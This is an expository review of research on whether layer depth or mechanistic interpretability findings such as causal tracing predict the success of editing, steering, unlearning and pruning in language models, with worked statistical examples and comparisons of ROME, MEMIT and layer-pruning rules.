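# Structural and Mechanistic Predictors of Steering, Editing, Unlearning and Pruning Outcomes

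## What is being predicted, and how predictors are compared

Researchers can change a trained neural network without retraining it from scratch. Four kinds of change are common in work on language models. Editing replaces one fact with another, steering pushes the model's behaviour in a chosen direction while it runs, unlearning removes knowledge the model should no longer have, and pruning removes parts of the network to make it smaller. All four are interventions, and their measured results are intervention outcomes.

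Anyone who wants to steer, edit or prune a model, or make it unlearn something, has to decide where in the network to act and would like to know beforehand whether the change will work. Trying every option is rarely feasible. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of possible layer sets grows rapidly (there are 4,960 ways to choose three layers out of 32) and that steering at a bad layer can be worse than not steering at all.

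Forecasts draw either on simple structural facts, such as how deep in the network the change is, or on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that in the language model GPT-J, the choice of layer predicted editing success far better than evidence about where the model stored the fact. This finding added to doubts about whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps in changing it.

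### Layers, blocks and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 26 of them in the small model Gemma-2-2B and 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions. The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately, and researchers often credit it with retrieving facts. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, as in this simplified form of an equation from Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*:

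vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a projection called the unembedding converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token.

Because each layer adds its output to a running sum, a researcher can add a vector at some layer and change the input to later layers, or delete a layer and pass its input straight to the next one. The simplest way to specify the location of such a change is by layer index. Relative depth divides that index by the index of the last layer, so it runs from 0 to 1 and allows comparisons between models of different sizes.

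### Four interventions and their outcomes

A typical edit starts from the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", whose true completion is Spain, and tries to make the model answer Sweden. The editing method ROME does this with a small change to one weight matrix, in the MLP block of one chosen layer. Hase and colleagues measure the result with a rewrite score, the gain in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest gain possible:

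rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

If an edit raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is the increase divided by the largest possible increase, 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90. A paraphrase score repeats the calculation on reworded prompts. A neighbourhood score measures whether answers about similar subjects stay the same, for example whether an edit about Paris also changes the model's answers about Marseille.

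Steering adds a vector to the residual stream at run time and leaves the weights unchanged. The vector is most often a difference of means, which is the average activation on prompts with the wanted answer minus the average on the other prompts. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) steered prompts about London towards "Paris". When steered at layer 22, Gemma-2-2B continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while the same procedure at layer 13, the middle of the network, had no effect. Billa usually measures the change in the target token's probability. Other researchers count how many wrong answers flip, or look for the smallest steering strength that produces a set change in behaviour.

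Unlearning aims to remove the influence of one set of data, the forget set, while preserving what the model learned from another, the retain set. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models on the email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licences of invented people, then tried to remove half of them. By their criteria, unlearning succeeds if the model stops producing a forgotten person's details, even when questions are paraphrased, its answers on the retain set stay the same, and unlearning takes less compute than retraining. These output tests can overstate how well a method works, because erased knowledge sometimes returns after a little further training, which is called relearning. Predicting immediate forgetting is therefore different from predicting lasting forgetting.

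Whether pruning works also depends on which outcome is measured. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed blocks of consecutive layers and then "healed" the models with a short round of fine-tuning. They mainly measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%. Llama-2 models kept their accuracy until about half of their layers were removed, then dropped abruptly to chance. However, the healed models' prediction error on ordinary text rose slowly, with no jump at that point, and performance on reasoning tasks fell with any amount of pruning.

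### Three classes of predictor

A structural predictor uses only position or size, such as layer index, relative depth, width or token position. Examples include the rule "steer the middle layer" and the simplest pruning rule that Gromov and colleagues tried, which removes the deepest layers but keeps the last one. Neither rule requires running the model to choose the layers.

A measured-importance score requires running the model, or at least inspecting its weights, but no theory of what the parts compute. Gromov and colleagues' main pruning method measures the angle between the vector that enters a block of layers and the vector that leaves it. A small angle means that the block changed the vector little, so the block is a candidate for removal. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) describes two related scores. ShortGPT also compares a block's input with its output, while Shortened-LLaMA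 deletes a layer and records how much worse the model predicts text. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) uses a measured-importance score for steering, ranking layers by how closely the difference vectors from many pairs of contrasting prompts point the same way.

Mechanism-derived predictors start from a finding about how the model computes or stores something. Causal tracing is the best-known source of them. In an example from Hase and colleagues, a model asked which city the Space Needle is in gives Seattle a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle" lowers that probability to 0.001. The researcher then runs the noisy prompt again, but copies in the clean activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the lost probability returns. Repeating this for every position gives a map of where information about the answer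 is present.

Circuits and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are two other tools in this class. A circuit is a subgraph of the model's components and connections that is said to carry out a particular behaviour. An SAE is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few directions out of many thousands. Researchers call these directions features, and often find that a feature corresponds to a recognisable concept.

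A correct finding about a model's mechanism can still predict outcomes poorly. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) planted synthetic facts in known parts of a model and built a locator to find them. The locator reached an AUROC of 0.98 (AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5). But the place where a fact was stored was the better place to intervene in only 17 of 36 cases.

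Many studies also include a random control, an intervention of the same size at a randomly chosen place. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compares the parameters selected by causal tracing and by a hand-derived account of fact lookup with random selections of the same number of parameters. A localization that beats the random control carries some information, but this comparison does not show whether a simple layer rule would have done as well, since a random choice is not a structural predictor.

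The classes overlap. The logit lens applies the unembedding to an intermediate layer to find which token has the highest logit there. Billa's score is the share of prompts on which that token is the right answer. Computing it takes one forward pass per prompt and no training, so it resembles a measured-importance score. But Billa's reason for expecting it to work is a claim about computation, namely that a steering vector acts through the same output projection as the lens.

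Position rules can also come from mechanistic analysis. Causal tracing drew attention to the last token of a fact's subject, and ROME works better on average when it edits at that token. "Edit at the last subject token" is therefore a structural rule that interpretability helped to find. Position rules can also correct for errors in measured scores. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) reports that pruning pipelines usually leave the first four and last two layers intact because their importance scores tend to be too low.

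### Which layer, which target, how much damage

Studies often conflate three forecasting questions. Researchers can use structural predictors to answer only one of them, which layer to act on, and most comparisons between rules and scores are about that question.

Predicting which fact, concept or sample will respond to an intervention is a separate problem. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered 100 SAE features at a single layer of Gemma-2-2B and looked for the smallest strength that raised the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. That strength was between 2 and 10 for 88 features, and the other twelve did not produce the increase at any strength tested. Because all 100 features have the same layer index, it cannot explain the differences between them. Structural predictors are almost useless within one layer, though token position may still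 vary, so any successful prediction there has to come from measurement or mechanism.

Errors that form at similar depths can also respond very differently to steering across models. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) examined sign errors in mathematics in five models on two tasks. In all ten combinations of model and task, most of the wrong signs formed in the last quarter of the network, but the share of errors that steering flipped ranged from 4% to 93%.

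The third question is how much else the intervention will change. Khan and colleagues left side effects for later work. Their predictor ranks features by how little force they need, and a high rank does not guarantee safety. In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) forecast the intended effect and the side effects separately. On Qwen3-1.7B, they tested a predictor that used the model's initial confidence, descriptive data such as the layer, and localization signals. It reached an AUROC of 0.68 for whether steering would shift the target answer, but only 0.54, barely better than guessing, for damage to unrelated abilities.

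Side effects may also depend on properties that location in the model does not capture. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six models that differed in how separately they represented biology and other knowledge. When the models had forgotten the same amount of biology, the best-separated ones had lost about a quarter as much of the knowledge they were meant to keep as the most entangled one. This held for two of three unlearning methods, and the third showed a smaller effect in the same direction. All six models had the same depth and width, so neither could have predicted the difference.

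### R², rank correlation and partial correlation

Suppose someone has a mechanism score for each of nine edits before making them, with three facts edited at each of three layers. The numbers are invented.

| Layer | Mechanism score, three facts | Edit success of the same facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1, 2, 3 | 20, 25, 15 |
| 20 | 4, 5, 6 | 55, 45, 50 |
| 30 | 7, 8, 9 | 75, 80, 85 |

The variance explained, R², is the share of the variation in outcomes that a regression accounts for. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the regression's summed squared errors to the summed squared distances of the outcomes from their mean. Predicting outcomes from the mechanism score with a straight line gives an R² of 0.88. The rank correlation, usually Spearman's ρ, uses only the order of the cases, and here it is 0.90. Judged by either number alone, the mechanism score looks like an excellent predictor.

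Layer alone, however, gives an R² of 0.97. Adding the mechanism score to a regression that already contains the layer leaves it at 0.97, so the gain in R² is zero. Partial correlation leads to the same place by another route. Take out of the scores whatever a line in layer index can predict, do the same with the outcomes, and correlate the remainders. The scores leave −1, 0, 1 at every layer. The outcomes leave 0, 5, −5 at layer 10, then 5, −5, 0, then −5, 0, 5. The correlation between the two sets is exactly zero. The score rose with depth, success rose with depth, and the score contributed nothing of its own. (At layer 30 it does order the three facts perfectly, while at the other two layers it leans the wrong way. A pooled figure averages over such differences, and with three facts per layer they could easily be noise.)

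Billa correlated the logit-lens score with the steering effect across the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. For geography questions, the rank correlation was 0.758, but the partial correlation with layer held constant was 0.372 and no longer significant at the 5% level. Pooled over five families of questions, the two correlations were 0.777 and 0.507. In one family, where the model had to continue sequences of days, months or letters, the partial correlation was higher than the rank correlation. The rank correlations are Spearman and the partial ones are Pearson, which measures straight-line association, so the size of the drop is only approximate.

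Another problem is that the control fits a straight line in layer index, but the logit-lens score was zero in the first 16 layers for every family and climbed steeply from about layer 18. Some of the 0.507 that remains after the control may therefore still reflect depth.

Holding depth constant can also understate a mechanism's importance. If late layers steer well because the concept has by then become readable to the output projection, depth and the mechanism score carry much of the same information, and a partial correlation leaves out what they share. A value near zero means that the mechanism score adds little to a forecast that already uses depth, but the mechanism may still be part of why depth matters.

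Rank correlation and R² can also disagree. In Khan and colleagues' strongest result, from a layer of Gemma-2-9B, features with many close neighbours among the SAE's directions needed weaker steering, with a rank correlation of −0.546. Yet R² on held-out data was near zero across their experiments. They attribute this partly to testing only a handful of steering strengths, which left many features tied. Their measure can help in deciding which features to try first, but it cannot predict how strongly to steer them.

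### A rule fixed in advance and a fitted layer effect

"Layer predicts success" can mean two things. It can mean that a researcher chose a rule, such as "steer the middle layer", before intervening. It can also mean that a researcher intervened at many layers, recorded the outcomes, and then fitted a regression with layer as a categorical variable, as Hase and colleagues did. Such a regression gives each layer its own average, estimated from the same outcomes it is then used to explain.

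In the invented data, the fitted layer averages are 20%, 50% and 80% success, and they account for 97% of the variance. This high R² shows that layers differ consistently, but not that anyone could have identified the best layer in advance. Only a rule fixed in advance is a forecast. Someone who had decided beforehand to edit the middle layer would have chosen layer 20 and got 50% success, when layer 30 would have given 80%.

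A researcher can turn a fitted effect into a forecast by applying it to new cases, for example by choosing the layer on one batch of facts and testing it on another. Papers do not always make clear whether they report a fitted effect or a forecast. In *Where to Steer* (2026), the "fixed layer" baseline is the layer that steers best on average in a sweep across all layers. This baseline is harder to beat than the middle-layer rule, but finding it takes far more computation. Gromov and colleagues' rule of dropping the deepest layers was also partly fitted, since they thought of it after studying the angles between layers in several model families. However, it can be applied to a new model as a fixed rule, with no further computation to choose the layers.

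The same precautions apply to mechanism-derived predictors, because a researcher who has already seen the outcomes can choose layers, a direction and a success threshold that fit them. Agarwal and colleagues chose theirs on a discovery batch of 1,000 cases and fixed the targets and pass criteria before scoring 2,253 new ones. They passed 23 of their 29 preregistered checks and report the six failures.

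## Regression studies of factual editing

Doubts about whether localization helps with editing come mainly from a study that Hase and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2023. They tested, one fact at a time, whether finding a fact inside a model helps in changing it, and found almost no connection. The success of ROME and MEMIT, two fact-editing methods from 2022 that used causal tracing to choose which layers to change, had looked like good evidence that it does help.

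### Why ROME and MEMIT edit early-to-middle layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the subject cut the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored clean activations one at a time and found two places where this raised the probability substantially. One was the end of the prompt in the last layers, as expected, since the model is about to produce its answer there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring a single vector at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points.

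Next they tested whether MLP or attention blocks were responsible. Restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. They then repeated the tracing with the MLP blocks at that token frozen in their noisy state. Restoring clean vectors in the lowest layers now had no effect, which suggests that the effect of these vectors had depended on the MLP blocks above them. Freezing the attention blocks instead did not remove the effect. They inferred that MLP blocks in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add stored information about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

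ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) turns this account into an edit. It treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP block as a lookup table, in which a key vector k stands for the subject and W times k gives a value vector v with the remembered facts. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME reads the key k* from the MLP's activations at the last subject token, averaged over several random opening texts. It then uses gradient descent to find a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris". Finally it changes the matrix so that the key retrieves the new value:

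new W = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C describes how keys are distributed in ordinary text and is there to keep the change from disturbing other keys. Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives exactly v*.

The same team built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records for testing whether an edit can make a model adopt a false fact. After ROME edits on GPT-2 XL, the false answer was more probable than the true one for almost every edited prompt and for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For prompts about similar subjects, the true answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. The team also tried edits at every combination of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best to new wordings at the 18th layer, which is among the layers where tracing effects were strong. The team took this match between the editing and tracing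 results as confirmation that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

MEMIT extends the method to thousands of facts at once. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) traced 501 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, and repeated the test with frozen MLP blocks. Freezing made a large difference up to layer 8 and little after that, so they spread each edit evenly over layers 3 to 8. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT got 96.7% of the edited facts right, compared with 21.0% for ROME, which had to make the edits one after another.

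"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" also tested MEMIT on a group of late MLP layers with low tracing effects. The edits were considerably worse, and the paper credited causal tracing with identifying the better layers. But it compared four high-effect groups with only one late group, so a simple rule to avoid late layers would have predicted the same result. Its appendix gives another reason for doubt, because the best single layer for editing GPT-J by fine-tuning was 21, far outside the range that tracing had picked out. The best depth evidently depends on the editing method as well as on the fact's location.

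### Turning a fact into a data point

The agreement between tracing and editing in the ROME study was between averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues wanted to know whether it held for individual facts, which requires a tracing score and an editing score for the same fact at the same layer. Their tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that restoration brings back:

tracing effect = (probability with restoration − probability with noise) / (clean probability − probability with noise)

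In an example with invented probabilities, GPT-J assigns Spain 0.80 on the clean CounterFact prompt about the Autonomous University of Madrid and 0.05 when the subject is noisy. Copying in the clean MLP outputs of layers 4 to 8 at one token raises the probability to 0.35. This recovers 0.30 of the 0.75 lost, so the tracing effect is 0.40. Hase and colleagues restored five neighbouring layers at a time, measured the effect at each token, and used the largest value as the score for the middle layer, here layer 6.

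The rewrite score comes from a separate experiment on the unchanged model, in which ROME edits layer 6 so that the model answers Sweden. If the edit raises Sweden's probability from 0.02 to 0.90, as in the earlier example, the rewrite score is about 0.90. At layer 6, this fact then contributes the pair (0.40, 0.90), its tracing effect and its rewrite score. If tracing effects predict editing success, facts with larger tracing effects should tend to have higher rewrite scores.

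The two numbers are for different answers, since tracing restores "Spain" and the edit installs "Sweden". Hase and colleagues later varied the editing task to test whether this difference explained their results.

### Results on GPT-J

Hase and colleagues sampled about a tenth of CounterFact and kept only facts that GPT-J already knew, so that there was something to locate. They counted a fact as known if the right answer appeared within the first 36 tokens GPT-J generated. This left 652 facts. They edited at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. Layer 6 is ROME's default for GPT-J (layer 5 in the ROME code, which numbers layers from zero).

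Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside the range of layers that MEMIT edits, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Editing at layer 6 still worked, with an average rewrite score of 99%. Among edits at that layer, tracing effect and rewrite score had a statistically significant correlation of −0.13, where a positive one was expected. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

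Hase and colleagues then pooled the layers and fitted three regressions to the rewrite scores.

| Predictors of ROME's rewrite score | R² |
|---|---|
| Edit layer, as a category | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both, with a separate tracing slope for each layer | 0.948 |

The last regression allowed the relationship with tracing to be strong at some layers and weak or reversed at others. This gave tracing more chance to improve the fit, but R² rose by only 0.001.

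### Five editing problems

Tracing may predict editing success poorly because replacing a fact is a different task from finding it. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four more editing problems, some closer to the tracing procedure, and ran all five with four editing methods. The methods were ROME, MEMIT (spread over five layers), and fine-tuning on either one layer or five adjacent layers, with a cap on how much any weight could change. The table gives the lowest and highest R² across the four methods when layer is the only predictor, and the largest increase from adding tracing results.

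| Problem | Goal in the Madrid example | R² for layer alone | Largest gain from tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Answer Sweden | 0.68 to 0.95 | 0.002 |
| Tracing Reversal | Give the answer the model gave when the subject was noisy | 0.07 to 0.75 | 0.015 |
| Fact Erasure | Make Spain less probable | 0.64 to 0.93 | 0.003 |
| Fact Amplification | Make Spain more probable | 0.38 to 0.91 | 0.011 |
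| Fact Forcing | Answer Spain even though the subject is noisy | 0.35 to 0.70 | 0.032 |

Hase and colleagues report that layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average across the twenty combinations. The values in their appendix average 61.5%, but the difference is unimportant. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance. The Fact Erasure result is perhaps the most damaging for tracing, because knowing where a model stores a fact ought to help in removing it. That finding later inspired experiments on unlearning.

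Fact Forcing was the only case in which tracing partly succeeded as a predictor. With fine-tuning, tracing alone explained about 10% of the variance, but layer also explained most of that. Adding tracing to the layer regression raised R² from 0.697 to 0.724 when one layer was edited, and from 0.634 to 0.666 when five were. In both cases, tracing accounted for about 9% of the variance that layer had left unexplained. With ROME and MEMIT, adding tracing raised R² by less than one percentage point.

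Hase and colleagues attribute the improvement to the noisy input. Fact Amplification also tries to raise the probability of the same target answer, but it uses a clean prompt, and tracing helped less there. Tracing effects therefore have some value for an edit that closely resembles tracing. However, few people need a model to recover facts from garbled subjects. Even for this problem, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

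### Robustness checks

Hase and colleagues changed most of their settings to check whether their null result depended on them. Restoring ten layers at a time instead of five gave nearly identical results, as did switching to GPT-2 XL, where they edited 14 layers. On zsRE, a question-answering dataset, layer explained 79.5% of the variance in ROME's rewrite scores and tracing explained 4.2%. Another localization method, which sets activations to zero and measures how much of the correct answer's probability is lost, did not predict editing success either.

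One check used the tracing effect at the last subject token, where ROME acts, instead of the largest effect over all tokens. There was still no positive correlation at any layer of GPT-J. Another check addressed the possibility that most facts are spread across so many layers that editing any layer would reach part of them. Hase and colleagues picked out the 74 facts with tracing effects concentrated in a few layers. For those facts, a regression on layer alone had an R² of 0.927, and adding the tracing effect raised it to 0.929.

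### How much of the 0.947 comes from one layer

Despite the high R² for layer, success varied little across most tested layers. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28. An illustrative calculation shows that a single bad layer can produce a very high R² by itself.

Suppose that eight layers have an average rewrite score of 0.98, that the ninth has 0.20, and that scores within each layer have a standard deviation of 0.05. Then:

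variance between layers = (1/9)(8/9)(0.98 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.060

variance within layers = 0.05² = 0.0025

R² = 0.060 / (0.060 + 0.0025) ≈ 0.96

Without the ninth layer, the averages are all equal and R² falls to zero. Layer would then look useless as a predictor, even though the facts and the editing method are the same.

The real figures seem to be even more lopsided. Hase and colleagues plot the layer averages without listing them, but they report a root-mean-square error of 0.073 for the layer regression. Squaring this gives an unexplained variance of about 0.0053. This is 5.3% of the total variance, so the total must be about 0.10. With eight layers averaging near 0.98, the variance can be that large only if the average at layer 28 is close to zero.

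The other eight layer averages all lie between 0.96 and 1, so the variance between them is at most 0.02², or 0.0004. If scores within those layers vary about as much as in the whole sample, layer explains at most about 7% of the variance in those layers' scores. This bound is rough because the spread at layer 28 may differ from the spread elsewhere. But for ROME's rewrite score, the layer effect is mostly the difference between the last layer and the rest.

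ROME fails at layer 28 because it is the last layer. ROME writes the new answer at the last subject token, and only attention in a later layer can carry it to the end of the prompt. The architecture is therefore enough to rule out layer 28 without a regression. The 0.947 supports avoiding that layer but gives little guidance on choosing among the others. GPT-2 XL's results need the same caution, since its tested layers also included the last one.

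The choice of layer moderately predicted whether a ROME edit would generalise, explaining 27.9% of the variance in scores on paraphrased prompts. It barely predicted side effects on neighbouring subjects, where it explained only 1.1%. Hase and colleagues also measured how much an edit disturbed the model's general description of the subject, for instance whether moving an island to another country made the model stop treating it as an island. Later layers generally did better on this measure, the opposite of the trend for most other scores.

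Tracing still failed to show which facts were easier to edit at a given layer, even where success was far from guaranteed. Each correlation compares facts edited at the same layer, so the failure at layer 28 cannot explain the correlations at layer 6 and the other layers. The rewrite-score results are weaker evidence because nearly every edit succeeded, which left little variation to predict, and the researchers had tuned the methods to score just below the ceiling. This is less of a problem for paraphrase scores, which varied more. Adding tracing to the regression for those scores raised R² from 0.279 to 0.303, about 3% of the variance that edit layer left unexplained. For the average of the rewrite, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, the relationship with tracing was somewhat negative at most layers.

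### Where tracing did help

Tracing has been a better guide to which token to edit, as Hase and colleagues concede. Before the ROME study, there was no obvious reason to edit at the last token of the subject rather than at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Strong tracing effects at the last subject token suggested editing there, and those edits worked best in the sweep over layers and tokens.

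They caution that the evidence consists of averages, and that a fact-by-fact regression on token position, like the one they ran on layers, would be more convincing. Their study does not include one. Still, someone deciding where to edit a new model mostly needs a good default, and an average is enough for that.

Tracing was less useful for choosing which kind of block to edit, because both attention and MLP blocks can show large tracing effects. Researchers had to test actual edits. In the MEMIT experiments, Meng and colleagues found that editing attention blocks worked considerably worse than editing MLP blocks.

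The token result has since held up in two masked diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, which Park and Jo (2026) traced and edited in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. These models fill in hidden tokens in any order and can attend to the whole text at once, so the last subject token need not have a special role in them. In both models, tracing effects at the subject peaked at its last token, in early-to-middle MLP layers. Editing performance also peaked at that token, remained strong at the first subject token, and dropped sharply at positions after the subject.

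The match was looser for layers. Edits succeeded across a broad range of layers and worked best in the early-to-middle ones. That range overlapped with the one identified by tracing but did not match it exactly, so Park and Jo chose their layers by testing them.

### Newer models and methods

There are few direct replications of the regression. Later papers often cite Hase and colleagues, but the follow-up that *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) mentions as corroboration is Peter Hase's own doctoral thesis. There appears to be no comparable fact-by-fact test of AlphaEdit, a widely used 2025 method that restricts the weight change to protect other knowledge. Most of the newer evidence concerns how well edits work when causal tracing is used to choose the layer.

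In the most thorough test, Datta and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B on five datasets, mainly with R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME. They tried every layer for each fact and recorded the best one. They then compared these layers with a single layer used for the whole dataset, which they call a golden layer.

The individual layers were chosen with hindsight, so their score is a ceiling for any method that picks a layer per fact, including perfect causal tracing. The fixed layer usually came close to this ceiling, so knowing the best layer for each fact would have added little. On CounterFact with GPT-2 XL, the fixed layer reached a rewrite accuracy of 0.987, against 1.000 for the individually chosen layers. The notable gaps were on WikiBio, a set of biographical sentences, where the fixed layer scored 0.826 against 0.890 on GPT-2 XL and 0.854 against 0.930 on Gemma3-12B.

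The fixed layer can also be chosen in advance. Datta and colleagues tried every layer on about 10% of each dataset, chose one, and tested it on the rest. For WikiBio on GPT-2 XL, this gave the same layer as choosing with the test data. The layers chosen by causal tracing scored only 0.689 on GPT-2 XL and 0.682 on Gemma3-12B, losses of 14 and 17 points. A layer chosen on one dataset usually worked on the others, with an average loss of about two points in rewrite accuracy.

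Trying every layer is slow, so the paper also proposes a measured-importance score. For each layer, the score is the inner product of the model's loss gradients for the old and new answers, summed over a sample of facts. The layer with the highest score is selected. On zsRE, the paper compares this score with causal tracing and with the average of three randomly chosen layers, using figures that combine rewrite accuracy, generalisation and side effects.

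| Model | Random layers | Causal tracing | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.635 | 0.694 | 0.711 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.831 | 0.855 | 0.862 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.709 | 0.751 | 0.782 |

Causal tracing beat the random control on all three models, so its results are informative about where to edit. This is compatible with the regression study, because here tracing only has to find a good layer for a whole dataset. But the gradient score did better, although it is not meant to show where the model stores anything, and it was 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer. Tracing was sometimes about as slow as the full search. On Gemma3-12B, the layer selected by tracing was also worse than random on rephrased questions (0.704 against 0.769) and came out ahead overall because editing it left unrelated knowledge intact.

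Golden layers differ between models and between outcomes. For GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, the best layer for rewriting was 18, but the best for leaving other facts unchanged was 47, the last layer (counting from zero). An edit that barely affects the output does little harm to other facts. A rule about layers therefore needs to specify which outcome it predicts.

One comparison favours causal tracing over a structural rule. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) edited Gemma3 as a model of images and text, using trained networks to compute the weight changes. Layers chosen by causal tracing scored 75.0 on a demanding test of generalisation, against 70.9 for the rule "edit the last three layers". They did slightly worse on the matching test of side effects, scoring 17.4 against 19.8. The last three layers are a weak baseline, though,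 because late edits had done poorly in earlier work, and a fixed choice of middle layers would have been a harder test.

Part of the problem may be the tracing measurements themselves. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" gave layer 16, "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" gave layer 12, and "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" gave layer 20. These are only a few examples, but if the traced layer often changes this much with the wording, a single prompt gives a noisy estimate of where the fact is, and noise in a predictor weakens its correlation with any outcome. Hase and colleagues' null result would then reflect how poorly tracing locates a single fact more than whether location matters. Either way, tracing would not be a reliable way to choose which layer to edit.

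Many researchers no longer use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) takes its layers for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J from the original ROME and MEMIT papers, and its layers for Llama-2-7B from other earlier work. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies ROME to moral judgements, skips causal tracing and uses a software toolkit's default layer. A mechanistic finding has become a structural rule, with later papers reusing layer numbers from earlier ones. Those layer numbers may not suit a new model. In experiments on Llama-3, *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) found that editing earlier layers than researchers had assumed may work better.

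## Pruning contests between position rules and importance scores

Pruning allows a more direct comparison than editing does. The researcher uses each of two rules to choose the same number of layers to remove from the same model, then compares the accuracy of the two pruned models. Both are the same size, so any difference in accuracy comes from the choice of layers. The researcher also chooses the layers before measuring accuracy, whereas the editing regressions fit their layer averages to the editing results.

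Depth pruning removes whole layers, while width pruning shrinks each layer by removing MLP neurons, attention heads (the parallel units within an attention block) or channels (coordinates of the residual stream). Most contests concern depth pruning, because a position rule such as "drop the last eight layers" fully specifies what to remove. In width pruning, a layer's position can determine how much to remove from it but not which neurons to remove.

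### How the rules choose layers

The simplest rule, reverse order, removes layers from the last one backwards. Gromov and colleagues' version, described earlier, keeps the final layer and starts removing at the one before it.

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, score each layer by its Block Influence:

Block Influence = 1 − average cosine similarity between input and output

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way. If a layer's input and output have a similarity of 0.95, its Block Influence is 0.05. The method averages this score over all tokens in a sample of text (the calibration set) and removes the layers with the lowest averages.

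The angular distance that Gromov and colleagues use is a close relative:

angular distance = arccos(cosine similarity) / π

A cosine similarity of 0.95 gives an angular distance of about 0.10. The method measures this distance only at the last token, the one position that can draw on the whole text. More importantly, it scores a block of layers as a unit. To remove n layers, it compares the input to layer ℓ with the input to layer ℓ + n for every possible ℓ, and removes the block with the smallest distance. Two neighbouring layers that each turn the vector by 18 degrees might turn it 36 degrees in total, or the second might undo the first. Block Influence gives the layers the same scores in both cases, while the block distance is larger in the first case.

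Other scores estimate damage to the model's predictions. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. The perplexity rule, which Shortened-LLaMA uses, removes the layers whose individual deletion raises perplexity least. The Taylor score approximates this damage from gradients and weights, without deleting anything.

These scores vary greatly in how long they take to compute. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) timed the removal of a quarter of Llama-3-8B in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*. Cosine similarity took about 9 minutes on average, perplexity 4.6 hours and the Taylor score 10.4 hours. A position rule takes no time to compute, so a score has to outperform it by enough to justify the extra computation.

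### Nine layers out of 32

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, numbered here from 0 to 31. Men and colleagues list the nine layers removed from it using Block Influence, which can be compared with the layers selected under the two position rules.

| Rule | Layers removed |
|---|---|
| Reverse order | 23 to 31 |
| Deepest layers, keeping the final one | 22 to 30 |
| Block Influence | 21 to 29 |

Block Influence and the rule that keeps the final layer have eight of their nine removed layers in common. The only difference is that Block Influence removes layer 21 instead of layer 30. Two random choices of nine layers out of 32 would share between two and three layers on average. On Baichuan2-7B, another 32-layer model, Block Influence removed layers 22 to 30, the same set that the position rule would remove.

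The agreement is looser on larger models. On Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers, Block Influence removed layers 26 to 35, and the position rule would have removed 29 to 38. Still, both remove a single block of layers near the end, so comparing the score with the rule on models like these tests little more than where that block should start.

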